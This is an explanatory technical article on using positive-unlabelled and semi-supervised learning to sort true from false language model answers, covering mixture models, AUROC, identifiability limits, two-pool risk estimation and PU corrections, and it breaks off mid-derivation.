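# Sorting truthful from untruthful model outputs with positive-unlabelled and semi-supervised learning

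## The problem of sorting a mixed pool of model answers

Positive-unlabelled learning and semi-supervised learning are statistical methods for training a classifier (a program that sorts items into classes) when most of the items have no label. Medical records, a standard example, list the diseases that doctors have found in a patient, but an unlisted disease may be absent or undiagnosed. Researchers now also apply these methods to large language models, whose answers mix true statements with false ones that read just as well.

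Suppose a company stores 1,000 answers from a question-answering model, of which 700 are true and 300 are false. Nobody has checked the answers, so the company doesn't know which are true or how many. They form a mixed pool, meaning a set of items from two classes with no labels to show which class each item belongs to. *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) posed the task of sorting such a pool for language model outputs. Each item is a question together with its answer, because an answer such as "in 1905" may be true for one question and false for another.

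The standard description of the pool is a mixture of two probability distributions:

P_pool = α·P_true + (1 − α)·P_false

Here P_true is the distribution of the model's true question-and-answer pairs, P_false is the distribution of its false ones, and α is the share of true answers, or class prior. Each log entry can be pictured as the result of two steps: a biased coin lands on "true" with probability α, and the model then produces an answer from the matching distribution. The log contains the answer but not the result of the coin flip. With α = 0.7, a pool of 1,000 independent answers will hold about 700 true ones, give or take roughly 15. Du and colleagues instead use π for the share of untruthful answers, so π = 1 − α, and expect π to be fairly small in practice.

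To estimate membership for one answer is to estimate which of the two distributions it came from. The ideal result is a probability, and Bayes' rule gives it:

Pr(true | x) = α·P_true(x) / P_pool(x)

Suppose 20% of the true answers and 60% of the false answers share some feature. In the pool of 1,000, 140 true answers and 180 false ones would have it, so an answer with the feature would be true with probability 140/320, or about 44%. If α were 0.9, the counts would be 180 and 60, and the probability would be 75%. The probability that an answer with the feature is true therefore depends on the share of true answers in the pool.

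Most methods produce a membership score, which is weaker than this probability. It should be higher for answers from one class than for answers from the other. The scores rank the pool, and a threshold splits the ranking into presumably true and presumably false answers. The choice of threshold depends on α and on how serious each kind of mistake is. If the scores are correct probabilities, their average over the pool estimates α.

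### Four situations

Ordinary training relies on labels. It aims for a classifier with low risk, which is the average loss over the true distribution of items. The loss is a penalty for each wrong or hesitant prediction. Nobody can compute the risk exactly, so training minimises the average loss on a labelled sample instead. This average can't be computed on an unlabelled pool, because the loss on an item depends on its class. How well a classifier can learn to sort the pool therefore depends on what other information is available.

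If the mixed pool of 1,000 answers is all we have, we can look for structure in it, such as two clusters or a group of outliers, and assume that the structure follows truth. The sorting works only if that assumption holds. Lu, Niu and colleagues (2018) point out in *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier* that even perfect clustering can classify badly, because a cluster need not match a class. For example, if half of the questions were about sport, the answers might split by topic rather than by truth.

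**Two mixtures with different shares.** The company might log one pool from its model working with a search engine and another from the model working without it, with 85% of answers true in one and 60% in the other. Suppose true answers follow the same distribution in both pools, and false answers do too. Lu and colleagues proved that one can then estimate the risk of any classifier from two such pools without a single labelled answer, if one knows the share of true answers in each pool and in the population where the classifier will be used. False answers may not follow the same distribution here, because a search engine may change the kinds of mistakes the model makes as well as their number.

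Editors may have verified some answers as true while the rest of the pool remains an unlabelled mixture of true and false ones. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys methods for this setting, which is called positive-unlabelled (PU) learning. The setting is also common outside language models. In advertising, for example, a click shows interest, but someone who doesn't click may still be interested. PU methods can train a classifier without labelled negatives, given assumptions about how the positives were selected for labelling or how the two classes differ. Many of the methods also require α as an input.

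**A few labels of both classes plus a mixture.** In semi-supervised learning, someone checks a handful of answers, finds some true and some false, and leaves the rest of the pool unlabelled. The labelled answers allow a direct but rough estimate of the risk. The pool then helps to refine the classifier, for example through pseudo-labels, which an algorithm assigns and then treats in training as if they were correct. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses as few as 32 labelled answers. An observed error rate of 20% on 32 fresh answers has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

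### Embeddings and probes

All of these methods need each answer as a set of numbers, which a language model produces as it reads the text. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. This vector is called an embedding, or hidden state, and has about 4,000 entries in Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the computation as a running sum. Each layer adds the outputs of an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms the vector at each position separately.

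An answer has many tokens, so researchers must choose how to reduce it to a single vector. Du and colleagues put the question before the answer and take the embedding of the last token, by which point the model has processed both. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs many detection methods under one protocol, averages the embeddings of the answer's tokens by default. Either way, the log of 1,000 answers becomes a table with 1,000 rows and about 4,000 columns. Building that table requires access to the model's embeddings, which a service that returns only text does not provide.

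A probe is a small classifier that takes an embedding as its input. The simplest kind is linear:

p = σ(w·h + b)

The vector h is the embedding, w holds one weight for each of its entries, b is a constant, and the function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the probability that the answer is true. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the prediction error on labelled examples and does not change the language model. A linear probe divides the embedding space with a flat boundary and classes answers on one side as true. Du and colleagues use a slightly larger probe, a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, so its boundary can curve.

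If a probe predicts a property well on new answers, the property can be read off the embeddings. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding more than this, because the model may not use the information, and the probe may have picked up something that merely correlates with the property. Only the second problem matters much for sorting answers. A detector can work even if the model doesn't use the information, but a probe that has learned to recognise short answers, in a pool where the true answers happen to be short, will fail on questions where the true answers are long. The probe may also overfit. With 4,000 weights and a few hundred examples, a linear probe can usually fit even random labels perfectly, so only its accuracy on answers outside the training set is informative. Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on random labels as a baseline.

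A mixed pool is hard to sort because it has no labels for the probe to learn from. The methods differ mainly in what they use instead of labels.

### Measuring a score with AUROC

To compare membership scores, nearly all of this literature uses AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random truthful answer gets a higher truthfulness score than a random untruthful one. Six answers are enough to show the calculation:

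| Answer | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | true |
| B | 0.8 | true |
| C | 0.6 | true |
| D | 0.5 | false |
| E | 0.3 | true |
| F | 0.2 | false |

Four true answers and two false ones make eight pairs of one true and one false answer. Answers A, B and C each score above both false answers, which gives six pairs in the right order. Answer E scores above F but below D, which adds one more. Seven of the eight pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 87.5%. A tie would count as half a pair. Random scores give 50% on average, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

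The AUROC is named for the area under a curve that plots, for every possible threshold, the share of true answers above the threshold against the share of false answers above it. The medical review *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* also describes this area as the mean share of positives that a test catches, taken over all possible rates of false alarm. In the example, three quarters of the true answers rank above the first false one and all of them rank above the second, and the mean of 3/4 and 1 is again 7/8. Statisticians already knew the count of correctly ordered pairs as the Wilcoxon U statistic, a standard tool for comparing two groups by rank. *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* recounts that Hanley and McNeil showed in 1982 that the area is equivalent to this statistic.

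Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it requires no threshold. It also does not depend on α, so copying every true answer ten times would leave the value at 87.5%. This makes results from different pools easier to compare, but AUROC does not measure two things that a user of the detector needs. The first is the fraction of answers sorted correctly, which depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.55, the scores in the table sort five of the six answers correctly; with a threshold of 0.85, only three. The second is the fraction of accepted answers that are true, which, unlike AUROC, depends on α. Some papers, including one by Li and colleagues, treat hallucinated answers (the field's term for untruthful or unsupported ones) as the positive class and give them the higher scores. This reverses both the classes and the order, so the AUROC stays the same.

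### How an answer comes to count as true

A method that trains on unlabelled answers still needs a labelled test set to compute an AUROC, so a person or an automated grader has to decide which test answers are true.

Human checking is the obvious way to sort the answers, but it is expensive. Annotators have to look up each claim, handle questions on every subject, and all apply the same standard. Du and colleagues add that the labelling has to be repeated, because models and their outputs change and old labels describe the answers of an old model. Unlabelled answers, by contrast, accumulate at no extra cost wherever a model is in use. This difference in cost is the main reason for studying mixed pools.

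Experiments avoid most of the expense by using questions that come with reference answers. Du and colleagues use collections such as TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and TruthfulQA, 817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. One TriviaQA question is who became British prime minister after Arthur Balfour. A program compares the model's answer with the reference, Henry Campbell-Bannerman, using BLEURT, a language model that rates how close two texts are in meaning. The answer counts as truthful if its rating exceeds 0.5. As a check, Du and colleagues repeat some experiments with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording. Park and colleagues also label answers with BLEURT, and run their check with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

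The other common procedure uses a judge model to decide whether an answer is correct. In OpenHalDet the judge is GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. It receives the question, any accompanying passage, a list of acceptable answers and, where the dataset has them, a list of known wrong answers. It writes a one-sentence reason and chooses one of three labels: correct, hallucination or abstention. One example in its instructions asks for the richest person who did not finish high school. The acceptable answers include Amancio Ortega, the founder of Zara. The known wrong answers include Bill Gates, who finished high school but dropped out of university, so a response naming him counts as a hallucination. Li and colleagues exclude abstentions from the scoring. The pool in their tests therefore contains only responses in which the model gave an answer, and α is the share of those answers that are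 true.

Both procedures make mistakes, but even a flawless comparison would measure agreement with a reference answer rather than truth. Li and colleagues call their labels "reference-grounded" and note that these inherit the limits of the reference answers and of the judge. A true answer can be labelled untruthful because the dataset's compilers did not think of it or because the reference is out of date. In some datasets the reference is tied to a text. CoQA, a collection of conversational questions about short passages, includes one about which film "the article" refers to, and an answer to it counts as truthful if it fits the passage, whatever the facts outside it. A detector that scores well on such data has learned to predict whether an answer matches the reference, which is what "truthful" means throughout these experiments.

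## What one unlabelled pool can reveal, and what a second pool adds

In the earlier example, 320 of the 1,000 answers in the company's pool had a certain feature. Without labels, that count is all the company can learn about the feature. It is consistent with a pool of 700 true answers, 140 of them with the feature, in which the feature is a sign of error. It is also consistent with a pool of 400 true answers, 300 of them with the feature, in which the feature is a sign of truth. A million more answers would make the 32% figure more precise but would not help the company choose between these two explanations.

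An unlabelled pool is compatible with any function q(x) between 0 and 1 as the probability that answer x is true. For any such q, we can assign a fraction q(x) of the pool at each x to the true class and the rest to the false class, and the two classes together make up the pool exactly. Statisticians call such a mixture non-identifiable, because different components in different shares add up to the same P_pool. Knowing α, the share of true answers, narrows the choice of q but doesn't determine it. If 70% of the answers are true, any q that averages 0.7 over the pool remains possible.

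Even with a few labels, an unlabelled pool may not determine which items are positive. *Semi-Supervised Learning Literature Survey* (Zhu, 2007) gives an example in which each item is a number and the pool is spread evenly between 0 and 1. We know that each class is spread evenly over its own interval, that 0.1 is positive and that 0.9 is negative. The positives could fill the interval from 0 to 0.2 and make up 20% of the pool, or fill the interval from 0 to 0.6 and make up 60%. Both possibilities fit the pool and the two labels, but 0.5 is negative in the first and positive in the second.

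Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) concluded that unlabelled data cannot improve the guarantees of ordinary training without very strong assumptions about the labels. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) surveys such proofs, including a result by Golovnev and colleagues for a finite set of items where any combination of labels is possible. Even a learner that knows exactly how common each item is cannot beat an ordinary learner that is allowed twice the error and twice the chance of failure. One item's label carries no information about the labels of the others, so knowing how common the others are does not help to label them.

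The survey also describes a case, due to Niyogi, in which unlabelled items help greatly. The items lie on an unknown closed curve, and each class occupies one half of it. If the curve can have any shape, no fixed number of labels alone guarantees a good classifier. Once there are enough unlabelled items to show the curve's shape, a few labels can locate the two points where the class changes.

### Assumptions that make a split possible

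An unlabelled pool shows where answers are dense, but a cluster need not match a class, as in the earlier example of answers that split by topic. Methods that place the boundary between true and false answers where answers are sparse rely on perhaps the most natural assumption, that each class forms its own cluster. Zhu notes that when two bell-shaped classes overlap heavily, the best boundary passes through the densest part of the pool, where these methods will not put it.

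A second approach assumes that each class follows a distribution of a known form, usually a Gaussian, or bell curve, which has a centre and a spread. Only one pair of Gaussians, combined in one proportion, produces a given mixture, so a large enough pool determines each one's centre, spread and share of the pool. The expectation-maximisation algorithm estimates these values. It starts with a guess at the components, computes the probability that each item came from each one, refits the components using those probabilities, and repeats the last two steps, though it can get stuck on a poor solution.

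The assumed form may also be wrong, in which case unlabelled data can make a classifier worse. Zhu gives an example in which neither class is a single Gaussian. The pair of Gaussians that fits the pool best sorts only about half of the items correctly, while a pair with a worse fit sorts them much better, and the user could not detect this from the unlabelled pool alone.

The third kind of assumption concerns several features that are independent given the class. Suppose three programs each check every answer and vote "true" or "false", and that once we know whether an answer is true, one program's vote tells us nothing more about another's. Any tendency of the programs to agree must then come from the truth of the answers. Let d₁ be the difference between how often the first program votes "true" on true answers and on false ones, and define d₂ and d₃ in the same way. The covariance of two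 votes, a measure of how far they move together, is

c₁₂ = α(1 − α)·d₁·d₂

and likewise for the other pairs. The corresponding measure for all three votes together is t = α(1 − α)(1 − 2α)·d₁·d₂·d₃. Dividing t² by the product of the three covariances removes the unknown differences:

t² / (c₁₂·c₁₃·c₂₃) = (1 − 2α)² / (α(1 − α))

The company can compute the left side from the votes alone. If it is about 0.76, then α is 0.7 or 0.3, and the company can calculate how often each program votes "true" on each class. The method requires all three differences to be nonzero. With only two programs, the pool gives three independent frequencies for five unknowns, so the components stay undetermined. Zhu accordingly lists mixtures of this type, called multivariate Bernoulli mixtures, among those not identifiable in general.

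Independence is a strong assumption to make about real checkers. Three language models trained on much the same text will share many misconceptions, which will lead them to agree on popular false answers. Co-training, a related method, makes a similar assumption about two groups of features, each good enough to classify on its own. Zhu reports a proof by Balcan and Blum that co-training needs only one labelled item in the extreme case.

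### Naming the two groups

In the calculation with three programs, two values of α fitted the votes. Either 70% of the answers are true and the programs are mostly right, or 30% are true and a "true" vote is a sign of falsehood. This ambiguity affects every method that uses only the pool, however good its assumptions. Even if a method splits the 1,000 answers perfectly into groups of 700 and 300, swapping the groups' labels changes nothing in the data. Requiring a statement and its negation to get opposite labels does not help, because their labels are still opposite after the swap.

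The company can use outside knowledge to decide which group to call true. If it is sure that most answers are true, it can choose the larger group, but this becomes unreliable when α is near one half, and wrong when the questions are so hard that the model usually fails. Without such knowledge, someone has to check some answers. Dan, Leqi and colleagues (2018), in *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning*, describe semi-supervised learning as this same division of work, where the unlabelled items determine the regions and the labelled items determine which class each region belongs to.

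Castelli and Cover studied how many labels this takes, in two papers of 1995 and 1996. They assumed that the distributions of the two components are known and that nobody knows which component is which class. In the first paper the shares are known too; in the second, the pool is used to estimate them. Each labelled item then counts as evidence for one naming or the other, and the question becomes a standard statistical test between two hypotheses. Sinha and Belkin, in *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect*, restate the result. With l labelled items, the part of the error due to naming shrinks roughly as e^(−D·l), where

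D = −log( 2√(α(1 − α)) · ∫√(p₁(x)·p₂(x)) dx )

The integral measures how much the component distributions p₁ and p₂ overlap. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are disjoint, in which case one label is enough to tell which component is which. The feature from the start of the section, which 20% of true answers and 60% of false ones have, separates the classes poorly. Its overlap is √(0.2 × 0.6) + √(0.8 × 0.4), or about 0.91. With α = 0.7, the expression inside the logarithm is about 0.84, so each further label multiplies the bound on the chance of naming the components wrongly by that amount, and twenty labels bring the bound below 3%.

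Few labels are needed here because the components are already known, but learning the components from the pool can take many unlabelled items. Sinha and Belkin also restate a theorem by Ratsaby and Venkatesh for two equally common Gaussian classes with known spread and unknown centres. Its guarantee requires only a small number of labels, regardless of the number of dimensions d, but the number of unlabelled items it requires grows at least as fast as d³. For an embedding with 4,000 entries, d³ is 64 billion.

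Real classes are never exactly Gaussian. Sinha and Belkin proved that when the true distributions differ slightly from the model, labels reduce the error exponentially fast only until the excess error is about as large as that difference. After that, progress requires a method that doesn't rely on the model, and the excess error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√l, where l is the number of labelled items. More unlabelled items don't help, because they only give a more exact estimate of the best-fitting model, which is still wrong.

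If the pool contains more than two groups, each needs a name. Dan and colleagues showed that, under fairly general conditions, naming K classes takes on the order of K·log K labels. They compare the task to collecting a full set of coupons, where the last few take longest to find. If the company's answers fell into ten equally common clusters, for example by topic and truth together, it would have to check about 29 random answers on average to label at least one from each cluster.

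### Why one pool cannot measure a classifier's risk

One might hope to avoid splitting the pool altogether. Ordinary training needs only the risk of each candidate classifier, which is a single number, and it might be possible to estimate that number without learning which answers are true. For a classifier g, let L_T(x) be the loss on answer x if x is true, and L_F(x) the loss if x is false. The risk is

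R(g) = α·(mean of L_T over true answers) + (1 − α)·(mean of L_F over false answers)

The losses L_T and L_F can both be computed for every answer in the pool, because they depend only on the classifier's prediction. Lu and colleagues state in their Theorem 2 that no single pair of constants a and b makes the mean of a·L_T + b·L_F over one unlabelled pool equal the risk for every classifier. They assume that the two classes do not overlap, so that a perfect classifier exists. The theorem holds for the plain count of errors and for any bounded loss that is lower for a confident correct prediction than for a confident wrong one. It also holds for any share θ of true answers in the pool, even one chosen to make the task easier.

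The proof tests the proposed formula on three classifiers, and it can be followed using the error rate as the risk. A classifier that calls every answer true is wrong on all the false ones, so its risk is 1 − α. For every answer, L_T is 0 and L_F is 1, so the formula gives b, which must therefore equal 1 − α. In the same way, a classifier that calls every answer false shows that a must equal α. A perfect classifier has a risk of 0, but the formula gives θ·b + (1 − θ)·a, which is positive because a and b are both positive. With α = θ = 0.7, it gives 0.42.

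The theorem rules out only one kind of formula. The argument about q(x) at the start of the section shows that, without further assumptions, no calculation on the pool can recover a classifier's risk, because that risk can differ between two assignments of truth to the same pool.

Developers normally choose a method's settings on a validation set, a batch of labelled items held back from training. Lu and colleagues point out that an unlabelled pool cannot serve as one, because the risk on it is as unknown as the risk on the training data. Someone who sorts the company's answers by clustering therefore cannot use more of the same unlabelled answers to decide which layer's embeddings to cluster, where to put the threshold, or whether the result is better than guessing.

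### Estimating the risk from two pools

With a second pool the risk becomes computable, provided that the shares are known. Let the first pool have a share θ of true answers and the second a smaller share θ′, and let α be the share in the population where the company will use the classifier. Theorem 4 of Lu and colleagues states that, for any classifier and any loss,

R(g) = mean over pool 1 of (a·L_T + b·L_F) + mean over pool 2 of (c·L_F + d·L_T)

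with the coefficients

- a = (1 − θ′)·α / (θ − θ′)
- b = −θ′·(1 − α) / (θ − θ′)
- c = θ·(1 − α) / (θ − θ′)
- d = −(1 − θ)·α / (θ − θ′)

If 90% of the answers in the first pool are true, 40% in the second and 70% in the target population, then a = 0.84, b = −0.24, c = 0.54 and d = −0.14. The negative coefficients remove the contamination. The next table shows the total weight each class receives from the two pools.

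| Class and loss | From pool 1 | From pool 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers, L_T | 0.84 × 0.9 = 0.756 | −0.14 × 0.4 = −0.056 | 0.70 |
| True answers, L_F | −0.24 × 0.9 = −0.216 | 0.54 × 0.4 = 0.216 | 0 |
| False answers, L_T | 0.84 × 0.1 = 0.084 | −0.14 × 0.6 = −0.084 | 0 |
| False answers, L_F | −0.24 × 0.1 = −0.024 | 0.54 × 0.6 = 0.324 | 0.30 |

The losses that use the wrong label cancel, and the others keep their weights from the risk, α and 1 − α. For example, a classifier that calls 90% of true answers and 20% of false answers true has an error rate of 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 13%, in the target population. The company cannot see the 90% and 20% rates, only that the classifier calls 83% of the first pool and 48% of the second true. The formula gives 0.84 × 0.17 − 0.24 × 0.83 + 0.54 × 0.48 − 0.14 × 0.52, which is also 13%.

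The same calculation can be applied to held-out parts of the two pools, which also makes validation possible. If the first pool contains only true answers and the second has the target share α, the formula reduces to the one used in positive-unlabelled learning.

The estimate becomes less precise as the two shares get closer, because every coefficient is divided by θ − θ′. If the second pool were 80% true instead of 40%, c would rise from 0.54 to 2.7 and b would go from −0.24 to −2.4, so random fluctuations in the samples would have a larger effect on the estimate.

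Lu and colleagues tested the method on separating even from odd digits in MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. With one pool that was 90% even and another that was 10% even, a neural network misclassified 2.37% of the test images. The same network's error was 1.44% with all the training labels and 3.56% with a tenth of them. In a second experiment with fewer images, the error rose from 2.31% to 4.24% when the pools were 70% and 30% even instead of 90% and 10%. Misstating the shares of even digits by a fifth in either direction changed these errors by at most 0.05 percentage points.

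Lu, Lei and colleagues (2021) describe a problem that appeared later in *Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets via Surrogate Set Classification*. The estimated risk can fall below zero on a finite sample because two of its coefficients are negative, and networks then overfit. A 2020 version corrects the negative parts of the estimate.

### Ranking answers without knowing the shares

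A company that only wants to rank its answers needs much less. It can treat the first pool as if every answer in it were true and the second as if every answer were false, and compute the AUROC of a score between the two pools. This is the chance that a random answer from the first pool scores higher than a random answer from the second. Suppose the score's real AUROC, between true and false answers, is 80%, and the shares are again 90% and 40%. There are four kinds of pair:

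| From pool 1 | From pool 2 | Frequency | Chance that the first scores higher | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.8 | 0.432 |
| false | true | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| true | true | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.180 |
| false | false | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.030 |

The products add up to 65%. With general shares, the same sum simplifies to

AUROC between the pools = ½ + (θ − θ′)·(AUROC − ½)

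Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) proved this relation in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. Contamination pulls every AUROC towards 50% by the same factor, so the score that best separates the pools also best separates true from false answers. A second score with a real AUROC of 70% would reach 60% between the pools and still come second. To choose between the scores, one needs to know only which of θ and θ′ is larger, not their values. Knowing which is larger also solves the naming problem, since the true class is the one that is more common in the first pool than in the second.

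A classifier trained only to tell the two pools apart can rank answers by truth because, as Menon and colleagues showed, the probability that an answer came from the first pool always rises with the probability that it is true. A similar result holds for label noise. If a random process flips each label with the same probability, and that probability is below one half, whichever of two classifiers has the lower true error also has the lower expected error on the noisy labels (Diochnos, 2026, *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*).

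If the company knows only which share is larger, it cannot convert the 65% back into 80%, because that requires the gap θ − θ′. It can still find the threshold that minimises balanced error, the average of the two classes' error rates. But Menon and colleagues give strong evidence that this is essentially the only such measure whose best threshold doesn't depend on the unknown shares. Minimising the total number of mistakes, for example, requires more information.

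A small gap between the pools' shares also makes it harder to tell which of two scores is better. With shares of 90% and 80%, scores that separate truthful from untruthful answers with AUROCs of 80% and 70% would separate the pools with AUROCs of only 53% and 52%. With 1,000 answers in each pool, the standard error of each pool AUROC is about 1.3 percentage points, which is larger than the one-point difference between them.

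### When two pools of answers are comparable

Every result for two pools assumes that each class has the same distribution in both pools and only the class proportions differ. Lu and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by assembling the pools from images drawn from the two classes, but a company has to find pools that happen to meet the condition.

Easy and hard questions are an obvious source of pools with different shares of true answers, but the pools also differ in subject and wording. A true answer to an easy question might be "Paris", and a true answer to a hard one the name of a minor treaty. Suppose 10% of the answers in the easy pool and 80% in the hard pool concern obscure subjects, and that within each pool this percentage is the same for true and untrue answers. A score that only detects common subjects then separates the pools with an AUROC of 85%, although it can't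 distinguish true from untrue answers within either pool. If 90% of the easy answers and 40% of the hard answers are true, a perfect truth detector would reach only 75%, because each pool contains both true and untrue answers. Training to separate the pools would therefore favour the subject detector.

If the shares are known and a classifier scores clearly above ½ + ½(θ − θ′) at telling large pools apart, the condition must have failed. A lower score doesn't show that the condition holds.

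An ordinary test may not expose the mistake either. If half the answers in a test set are to easy questions and 90% of those are true, while the other half are to hard questions and 40% of those are true, a score that perfectly separates easy questions from hard ones has an AUROC of about 77% for truth. But that score is useless for choosing between two answers to equally hard questions.

Asking two models the same questions removes the difference in subject, and the stronger model's answers form the pool with more true ones. But each model has its own phrasing, which a classifier can learn to recognise, and the stronger model's true answers include many to questions the weaker one gets wrong. The stronger model's errors may also be of a different kind, such as subtle confusions instead of plain ignorance. Sampling one model at two levels of randomness keeps the questions and the model fixed,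 but more randomness can produce new sorts of mistakes. The condition that the pools differ only in their class proportions is more plausible for some medical data, where a disease may look much the same in two regions with different rates of illness, though the patients may still differ in age or in other diseases.

### More pools and weaker knowledge

A company could also divide its log into many pools, for instance one for each month. Lu, Lei and colleagues train a network to predict which pool each item came from, given the share of positives in every pool and in the target population. For an item with probability q of being true, the probability that it came from pool j is proportional to

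ρ_j·[(θ_j − α)·q + α·(1 − θ_j)]

where ρ_j is the pool's fraction of all the items and θ_j its share of true ones. A fixed final layer performs this conversion, so that the part of the network before it learns q itself. At least two pools must have different shares. An earlier method by Scott and Zhang instead matched the pools in pairs, which becomes slow when there are many of them.

The exact share of positives in each pool is often unknown. *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (Wu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) requires only knowing, for one pair of pools, which has more positives. In the paper's example, one of two regions has poor sanitation and so, presumably, more disease. The method first labels every item in the pool with more positives as positive and every item in the other as negative. It trains a network on these pseudo-labels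 for a short time, because networks tend to fit correct labels before they memorise wrong ones, and keeps the items whose pseudo-labels then look most reliable. It treats these items as clean samples of the two classes and uses them to estimate the share of positives in every pool. This step relies on an assumption called irreducibility, explained below with the estimation of α. The method then trains the final classifier by using the estimated shares in an existing method for known shares.

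The estimates of the class shares matter, since Wu and colleagues found that two leading methods performed poorly when given random shares instead of the real ones. In tests by Lu and colleagues, small errors did little harm, but outright guesses were harmful. The approach still assumes that each class has the same distribution in every pool. If the questions vary in difficulty, the items that the network rates most reliable could simply be the easiest and the hardest ones.

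## Learning from labelled positives and an unlabelled mixture

A company may struggle to find two pools of answers that differ only in their share of true ones, but it can create one of the pools by checking answers and keeping those that are true. This is the setting for positive-unlabelled (PU) learning, in which an unlabelled answer may be false, or true but unchecked.

### Two sampling schemes

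Suppose editors check a random 200 of the 1,000 logged answers and mark the 140 that turn out to be true, but keep no record of the false ones. Of the 860 unlabelled answers, 560 (65%) are true. This is the single-training-set scheme, in which the labelled positives come from the pool itself. In the case-control scheme, the labelled positives form a separate sample. For example, the company might have 140 verified answers from an earlier project and a log of 1,000 unlabelled answers, 70% of them true. *Single-sample versus case-control sampling scheme for Positive Unlabeled data* (2023) gives a medical example with one database of patients with a disease and another of the general population.

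The share of true answers among the unlabelled ones therefore depends on the scheme. The label frequency c is the fraction of positives that have a label. Removing the labelled answers from the pool lowers its share of positives from α to (1 − c)α / (1 − cα). In the example, c is 140/700, or 0.2, and the formula gives 0.56/0.86, the same 65%. Bekker and Davis warn that most methods work under either scheme but need a different derivation for each, so a user has to know which scheme a program assumes.

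Under both schemes, most methods assume that the labelled positives are selected completely at random (SCAR). Every positive must have the same chance of receiving a label, whatever its features:

P(labelled | x, positive) = c for every x

The labelled positives then follow the same distribution as all positives, P_true. Editors satisfy this condition if they check a random sample. If they instead confirm whatever is quickest to look up, easy facts will be too common among their labels. Real collections of verified answers often violate the condition, as a later section describes.

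### Correcting a labelled-versus-unlabelled classifier

The simplest approach treats every unlabelled answer as a negative and trains an ordinary classifier to separate labelled from unlabelled answers. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed how to convert its output into the probability that an answer is true. An answer has a label only if it is true and someone selected it, so

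P(labelled | x) = P(positive | x)·P(labelled | x, positive) = c·P(positive | x)

Under SCAR, the second step divides the classifier's output by c to get the probability that an answer is true. If c is 0.2 and the output is 0.15, that probability is 0.15/0.2, or 0.75. Among 100 such answers, 75 are true on average, and a fifth of those, 15, have a label.

The figure of 0.75 applies to an answer before we know whether it has a label. Of the 85 unlabelled answers in this group, 60 are true, so the probability for an answer that we know to be unlabelled is 60/85, or about 0.71. With g for the classifier's output, the general formula is

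P(positive | x, unlabelled) = ((1 − c)/c)·g/(1 − g)

A perfect classifier of this kind never outputs more than c, because even an answer that is certain to be true has only a 20% chance of being labelled. The threshold for calling an answer true therefore drops from 0.5 to 0.5c, which is 0.1 here. Dividing the outputs by c doesn't change the order of the answers, so a user who only wants to rank them doesn't need to know c or do the division.

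Under the case-control scheme, the classifier's odds, g/(1 − g), replace its output, g. With n_p labelled positives and n_u answers in the pool, P(positive | x) equals α·(n_u/n_p)·g/(1 − g). Under both schemes, the output has to be a well-calibrated probability, meaning that about 15% of the answers with an output of 0.15 have a label. Logistic regression usually comes close to this. Other classifiers, such as support vector machines, need an extra step to convert their scores into probabilities.

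The user also needs a value for c. Elkan and Noto estimate it as the classifier's average output over held-out labelled positives. In an artificial example with 20 such positives, they obtained 0.1928, against a true value of 0.2. The estimate is exact only if every labelled positive is certain to be positive given its features. If some true answers look like false ones, the classifier's outputs for them are lower and the average falls below c. The next section covers other estimates of c and α, which rely on weaker conditions.

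Elkan and Noto's second method uses the formula for unlabelled items to calculate training weights. It puts each unlabelled item into the training set twice, once as a positive with weight P(positive | x, unlabelled) and once as a negative with the remaining weight. An unlabelled answer with a classifier output of 0.15 counts as 0.71 of a true answer and 0.29 of a false one.

They tested both methods on database records of proteins. The labelled positives were 2,453 records from a specialised database of transport proteins, and the unlabelled pool held 4,906 records from a general one. They had already checked the pool by hand and found 348 positives in it.

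| Training method | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All true labels | 96.00% | 99.12% |
| Weighted copies | 95.68% | 98.99% |
| Division by c | 94.97% | 98.95% |
| Biased support vector machine | 94.65% | 98.95% |

The last row shows the leading earlier method. It penalises errors on labelled positives more heavily than errors on unlabelled items, and it finds the penalties by trial and error, which took 621 training runs for every one that the division needed. The AUROCs are almost equal because even a naive classifier ranks these records well. The pool was also easy because only 7% of it was positive, whereas most of the unlabelled items in a pool of model answers may be positive.

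### An unbiased estimate of the risk

Modern methods build the correction into the training objective. Du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama (2014), in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, started from the fact that the false answers are what remains of the pool once the true ones are taken away. Let g(x) now be a score that is positive when the classifier accepts an answer as true, and let ℓ be the loss, so that ℓ(g) is the loss if the answer is true and ℓ(−g) the loss if it is false. Write E_p, E_n and E_u for averages over positives, negatives and the pool. Because the pool is a mixture,

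E_u[ℓ(−g)] = α·E_p[ℓ(−g)] + (1 − α)·E_n[ℓ(−g)]

Rearranging gives the negatives' part of the risk without using any labelled negatives:

(1 − α)·E_n[ℓ(−g)] = E_u[ℓ(−g)] − α·E_p[ℓ(−g)]

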